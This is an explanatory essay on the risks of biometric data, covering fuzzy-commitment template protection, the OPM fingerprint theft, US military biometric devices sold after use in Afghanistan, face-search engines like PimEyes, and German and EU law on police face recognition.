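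After a leak, a fuzzy commitment system draws a new codeword and replaces the record. The old record and its secret no longer open anything, so they are fully revoked. But a copy of the finger made from a leaked print or image still gives a reading close to 101100, and the system will accept it with the new record just as it did with the old one.

It can also fail to hide that two records belong to the same person. XORing the two records cancels out the feature and leaves the XOR of the two codewords, which in this code is always another codeword, here 111111. If the bits were random, the records of two unrelated people would also give a codeword in 4 of 64 cases, so the result in this toy example is only weak evidence of a match. With the much longer codes of a real system, a chance match is very unlikely. Real readings differ slightly between enrolments, so an attacker would look for a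 result close to a codeword. Hansen (2012), in slides for a German data protection authority, asked whether people were getting used to giving the same fingerprint for a passport and for a gym. If two gyms used this scheme without further protection, someone with both databases could find their shared members without seeing any fingerprints.

The toy version is also too small to keep the feature secret. A thief could hash all four codewords, see which hash matches the stored one and XOR that codeword with the record, which would reveal 101100. A real system needs so many codewords that trying them all is impractical. But at a fixed length, a code that corrects more errors has room for fewer codewords, so a noisy feature is harder to protect. The bits derived from a real fingerprint are also not random, which helps an attacker guess them.

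### The thefts in Washington and the devices from Afghanistan

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was notifying 21.5 million people that intruders had taken their Social Security numbers and other sensitive information from background investigation records. That September, OPM (2015) announced that it and the Department of Defense had found archived records with additional fingerprint data. PBS reported that the known number of people whose fingerprints had been stolen rose from 1.1 million to 5.6 million. That was about a quarter of everyone affected.

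OPM told the public that the ability to misuse the fingerprints was limited for the moment but could change as technology evolved. Fortune (2015) objected that people can easily change their passwords but not their fingerprints. OPM's reassurance is reasonable if misuse means making fake fingers, since a thief abroad would still have to get to a reader that accepts them. But officials believed that the theft was a Chinese espionage operation, and PBS reported a fear that the prints could help China catch American spies. This would require no fake fingers, because an agent who travels under a false name still has the same fingerprints, and a reader at the border could match them with the stolen file. PBS gave no evidence that China had used the prints in this way. Ten years earlier, Pfitzmann had listed the exposure of people who deliberately keep multiple identities among the security problems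 of biometrics.

For such people, a stolen fingerprint record can do more harm than a stolen password. As well as posing as the owner, a thief can use the record to recognise them, and the owner cannot prevent this by closing an account or enrolling another finger.

The club found the same problem affecting people in far greater danger. After reports that the Taliban had captured American biometric devices, Matthias Marx, Krissler and other members bought six used ones through an online auction house. US forces had used such devices to check people at checkpoints and control local staff's access. Chaos Computer Club's *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (2022) reported that one contained the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people. It was last used in mid-2012, somewhere between Kabul and Kandahar. None of the devices encrypted its storage, and a well-documented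 standard password unlocked them. The buyer paid 68 dollars for the device with the database, according to IAPP's *Biometric database sold on eBay for $68*. The people in the database included known terrorists, but also US government contractors and people soldiers had recorded at checkpoints.

A Taliban fighter with such a device could identify a former contractor by pressing the man's own finger onto the sensor, with no need for a fake one. The club did not show that anyone had used this particular database to hunt people down, but the general danger was already real. *HIDE and SEEK* (kantorkel, snoopy and starbug, 2024) traces reports of biometric devices in Taliban hands back to 2016 and links to a report by the Afghan broadcaster TOLOnews about their use in a kidnapping in Kunduz.

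The club also wrote that the entire population of Afghanistan had been catalogued, but 2,632 records on a device are not enough to show that. A Bundestag paper reports that thousands of the devices were in use in Afghanistan and that the United States left 1,200 to the Afghan military. It also reports that the devices uploaded their records to a central US database, which contains millions of identities from around the world.

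The club alerted the manufacturer, the Pentagon and the German armed forces, but could still order another device two and a half months later. In November 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed much of the technical criticism. Its *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* found that some devices could not encrypt their data, because the department's policy did not require it, and that units did not consistently certify that they had wiped devices before disposal. Officials agreed to correct both problems. These changes can protect people scanned in the future, but they cannot protect data that somebody has already copied.

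The netzpolitik.org page *Biometrische Daten* describes another case, in which researchers got into a security company's platform that held the unencrypted biometric data of millions of people. They could read fingerprints, photographs and passwords, and replace the stored data. An intruder who put their own fingerprint into an employee's record could then get in without a copy of the employee's fingerprint, an attack that Krissler had described in 2004. The company can restore the record and employees can choose new passwords, but the company cannot give them new fingerprints.

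Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, made the same comparison in August 2026. "You cannot change your biometric features the way you change a password," he told the Stuttgarter Zeitung (*Biometrische Fernidentifikation*, 2026). He was discussing the politician Manuel Hagel's plan to use remote biometric identification against terrorism. This means identifying people at a distance, usually by face and without their cooperation. Keber thought the courts might end up deciding whether the plan could stand. His statement is correct, but passwords are an odd comparison for a camera in a public square. People there are not using their faces to log in, so they cannot switch to a passcode. The camera also recognises their real faces, so nobody has to forge a copy.

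## Why does Kurz oppose police searches by face?

In August 2025, Kurz called interior minister Alexander Dobrindt's plan for biometric searches of the internet dangerous and rejected it outright. Dobrindt wanted the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to look for people by comparing their faces with pictures online. Kurz objected that the millions of faces in photos and films that people share every day would become "biometric raw material" for automated police searches. Her statement for the club appeared alongside those of ten other groups in Humanistische Union's *Zivilgesellschaft kritisiert Unsicherheitspaket 2.0*.

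She also accused Dobrindt of ignoring European data protection rules, and she opposed his plan to merge police databases and analyse them automatically. She argued that the analysis would use records of people's everyday contacts with the police for purposes that had nothing to do with why officers made those records. Her complaint about the face search is similar, because the police would take a picture that somebody posted for friends or a sports club and use it for something else.

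The Chaos Computer Club's open letter of the same month, *Alle werden überwacht* (2025), said the plan would compare wanted people with the entire public internet, including social media and public chat groups. Staying off social media offers limited protection. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties organisation that challenges such laws in court, pointed out about a similar bill in Berlin that other people may post a photograph without the knowledge of the person in it.

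### How a search by face works

The commercial search engine PimEyes already offers the public roughly what the police want. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, reports that a subscription costs 32.90 euros a month and allows up to 75 searches a day. A search of this kind takes six steps:

1. A program goes through websites and collects pictures that contain faces.
2. Software measures each face and stores a template with a link to the page where it found the picture.
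3. The user uploads a photograph of the person they are looking for, and the software makes a template from that too.
4. The software calculates how similar this template is to each of the stored ones.
5. It ranks the most similar faces and displays them with their links.
6. The user decides which candidates are really the same person, and follows the links to find a name, an employer or a home town.

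The first two steps take place before anybody knows whom the police will look for. To find one suspect within seconds, the search engine must already have everybody else's templates in a database, and PimEyes has billions of them. A program could instead download the pictures afresh for every search, but it would have to process the same enormous number each time. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that an expert report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and a paper by the Bundestag's research service both concluded that the police could not search the internet by face without such a database.

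The BKA has run a smaller system of the same type since 2008. It compares a picture, such as one from a surveillance camera, with photographs in the national police database and gives officers a ranked list of candidates. According to Rochel's *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (2026), the database held 7.6 million photographs of about 5.4 million people in January 2026. Federal and state police offices ran about 313,500 searches in 2025, up from 121,000 the year before.

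For live identification, the police store templates of a few wanted people. A camera system makes a template of every passer-by, compares it with that short list, and can discard it immediately if it doesn't match. An internet search, by contrast, requires a lasting collection of uninvolved people's faces.

### How much does accuracy matter?

The club's hacks with copied fingers and eyes have little bearing on police searches, because the police don't need a person's cooperation to identify them. In a 2026 statement quoted by Köver, the club warned that face search engines make stalking and intimidation possible without the knowledge or consent of those affected. The statement didn't name a speaker.

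Errors still matter because wanted people are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and the police are looking for ten of them. The system recognises a wanted person 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would produce about 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be for the wrong person. The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate falls and everything else stays the same.

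| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Faces measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 | 7% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 44% | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 8 | 89% | 100,000 |

Better software can remove nearly all the false alarms, but it still has to measure 100,000 faces to find eight people. Officers can also dismiss some false alarms by looking at the pictures, but this is harder than it sounds because the software has picked out the strangers who look most like a wanted person.

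The first row resembles the results the interior ministry reported from Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the federal police tested three systems on about 300 volunteers in 2017 and 2018. The ministry announced a hit rate above 80 percent and a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, and considered the trial a success. The club objected that the ministry had reached 80 percent only by combining the three systems, and that the best single system had averaged 68.5 percent. It also put the false-alarm rate at 0.67 percent, which would mean about 600 false alarms a day among 90,000 travellers.

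The dispute depends on how the three systems are combined. Counting a hit whenever any of them recognises somebody raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while requiring all three to agree lowers both. The club was therefore right to insist on the false-alarm rate for the same combination as the hit rate.

The trial is out of date, however, as a measure of today's software. In NIST's one-to-many tests, the leading algorithms miss well under 1 percent of people when they search about 12 million good photographs. At that setting, about 0.3 percent of searches for somebody who is not in the collection produce a false match. The error rate of the BKA's system has also reportedly fallen below 1 percent since new software arrived in September 2024, Rochel writes. That figure does not separate missed people from false matches.

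Faces filmed from above in a crowd are harder to recognise than posed photographs, so a station camera will do worse than these tests suggest. NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms produced more false matches for some groups than for others, and that one-to-many searches affected Black women particularly often. The differences were small for some of the best algorithms. But critics who rely mainly on error rates have a weaker case every year. Kurz's 2025 statement does not mention error rates, and her objection would apply equally to a search that never made a mistake.

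### The demonstrators in Ulm

The club's magazine warned in 2005 of police identifying demonstrators by face, and a trial in Stuttgart has provided an example. Five pro-Palestinian activists are accused of breaking into the Ulm site of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. An officer of Baden-Württemberg's state criminal police office testified that he had examined pictures of a registered demonstration in Ulm to see whether the accused had come to police attention before the break-in. He identified two of the accused and four other people whom nobody has connected with the case.

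According to Rochel, who draws on a report in the weekly Kontext and on a defence lawyer, the investigation file contains the four people's faces, names, dates of birth and full addresses. It also includes remarks about them, such as a note attributing one person's presence at the demonstration to having been born in Gaza. The officer said he had followed a "principle of completeness" and checked whom else the computer could recognise, but reportedly did not answer when asked who had ordered the comparison and on what legal basis.

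David Werdermann, a lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, replied that no such principle allows the police to identify everyone who has ever demonstrated alongside a suspect. He considers the search unlawful without concrete signs that the others were accomplices. The police office declined to comment on the ongoing trial and said only that it collects personal data according to the law.

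If the account is accurate, the software worked as intended, and the harm came from correct matches. The case does not show that anyone stayed away from a later demonstration, and such deterrence is hard to measure. But somebody who learns that attending a lawful protest can put their address and birthplace in a criminal file has good reason to hesitate. If the officer used the BKA's system, he could recognise only people whose photographs the police already held, whereas with an internet search he could have tried to name everybody in the picture.

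### Where the law stands

The police do not yet have the power to search the internet by face, which was still only a plan in late October 2026, according to Rochel. In July 2026 the government sent the Bundestag a bill that would add a section 98d to the Code of Criminal Procedure. Related bills would give similar powers to the BKA and the federal police to prevent danger. Under the proposals, the asylum office could also search by face to identify applicants without a valid passport (AlgorithmWatch, 2026).

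Live identification has got further in the legislative process. In July the Bundestag voted for a new federal police law that allows it, in particularly dangerous situations, at railway stations and other places under the force's control (taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). The law needed an absolute majority of all members and got one only on the second attempt, on 25 September (ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it the same day (Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

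The two powers have very different safeguards. The table compares section 98d in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) with section 31b of the federal police law, as the interior committee recommended it in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026).

| | Internet search (draft section 98d) | Live cameras (section 31b) |
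|---|---|---|
| Whom the police may look for | Suspects and witnesses in cases of significant crime, if other methods would be much harder or hopeless | People who pose an urgent danger to the state or to life, people expected to commit terrorist offences, certain crime victims and missing people in danger |
| Who gives the order | A prosecutor, or investigators in urgent cases, with a prosecutor's decision within 48 hours | A court, or senior federal police in urgent cases, who must apply to the court within 24 hours |
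| Time limit | None, but no use of live data | 72 hours, with renewals |
| Checking of matches | No rule | Two trained officers separately, or one in urgent cases |
| Other people's data | Police delete it after the search unless it offers a lead in this or another case | Police may not store it if the match proves wrong |
| Who may supply or run the system | No rule | The federal police run it themselves, on a system from an EU or Schengen supplier |

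The EU's AI Act sets limits on both. It bans the police from identifying people live in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to use these exceptions needs its own law, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. Section 31b largely follows this pattern. The ban does not cover searches of recordings or of the internet. The Bundestag motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* criticised this gap. But since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that build or extend face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. This is a serious obstacle to the German plan, because the search depends on such a database.

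Some states have moved faster than the federal government. Police in Frankfurt have used live face recognition around the main station since July 2025, under a Hesse state law. Saxony's parliament gave its police extensive new surveillance powers in June 2026 (Pitz, *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen*, 2026). Schleswig-Holstein's government has proposed several forms of AI-supported surveillance (Schwarzbeck, *Direkt aus dem Roman 1984*, 2026). Thuringia's plans include face recognition, software that looks for suspicious behaviour, and automated data analysis (Chaos Computer Club, *Polizeigesetz*, 2026).

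Kurz made this accumulation of laws the subject of her keynote on 30 October 2026 at FIfFKon, a conference of critical computer scientists. Her announcement, *Jetzt einsatzbereit* (2026), describes a nearly silent round of digital rearmament by the German police and intelligence services while everybody else is talking about tech billionaires and superintelligence. It lists remote biometric identification alongside behaviour scanners, automated data analysis and more state spyware. "Silent" is an exaggeration, since more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the federal package by July, according to Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026). But the public had little time to discuss live identification in particular. The coalition parties added it to the federal police bill only days before the July vote, without a public hearing on it, as the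 digital rights lobbyist Michael Kolain complained in DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026).

### The case for the powers

Supporters of police searches by face can point to a success. Daniela Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for more than thirty years when a journalist put old wanted photographs of her into PimEyes in 2023. He found recent pictures of a woman in a Berlin capoeira group who looked like her. Police arrested Klette in Berlin in February 2024, though they attributed the arrest to a tip from the public.

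The search embarrassed the police, who could not legally have done the same. According to the Bundesregierung bill, investigators may compare faces with online pictures only by hand, using ordinary search engines. This takes staff time and can fail when there are too many pictures. One state estimated that suitable software would cost 100,000 to 200,000 euros a year to run, a modest sum for a police force, though the bill calls the estimate unreliable.

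Terrorism drove the political push for these searches. The previous government adopted an earlier version of the internet search after the deadly knife attack in Solingen in 2024, according to heise's *Facial recognition*, but that package failed in the Bundesrat. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig said it would be negligent to withhold such tools from the authorities, and promised that humans would still make the decisions (heise's *Digital dragnet search*). Markus Thiel, a professor of public law at the German Police University, told DW that he understood the criticism but thought the police needed these tools, and that he saw basically no problem with them if lawmakers worded the rules well.

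The rules for live cameras at least partly meet Thiel's condition. The list of wanted people is narrow, and a court has to agree. The federal police must count false matches and, starting two years after the system goes into operation, have it evaluated with a scientific institution. The 72-hour limit is weaker than it looks, because a court can renew the order repeatedly while the conditions still apply. Even under these rules, the camera measures the faces of all other passers-by. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that automatic licence plate checks interfere with drivers' rights even when the plate matches nothing. It allowed such checks only where the state can justify them, and a face is more sensitive than a plate.

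The draft for internet searches is harder to defend. Hubig's promise of human decisions would not have helped the four people in Ulm, since a human officer decided to find out who they were. Section 98d would require suspicion of a significant crime and a prosecutor's order, which might have stopped him. But it also covers witnesses, and an officer could argue that people who demonstrated with a suspect might know something. The draft would require the police to notify the person they searched for, but not the people whose online pictures they compared. With billions of pictures, notifying them all would be impossible.

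At the Bundestag's expert hearing in September 2026, Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP praised the federal plans for limiting access to particular cases and distinguishing public data from protected private communication. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch replied that the duty to delete data would achieve nothing in practice, and that people would have to assume their faces were in the database. Both can be right, because the safeguards restrict whom the police may look for and when, while Sombetzki and Kurz object to the database that must exist before the first search. The government comes close to conceding their point when it justifies the need for a special law in its bill by noting that an automated comparison could affect many uninvolved people.

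Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, told the hearing that using outside providers such as PimEyes would spare the authorities from collecting and storing the pictures themselves, which the EU's AI Act bans. Köver objected that the providers' own collections violate the same Act, so the police would be relying on someone else to break the rule for them. No authority has yet ruled that PimEyes falls under the ban, but its method closely matches the wording. The Federal Network Agency, which became responsible for enforcing the ban in Germany in summer 2026, had received one complaint about the company by October and would not say whether it was investigating.
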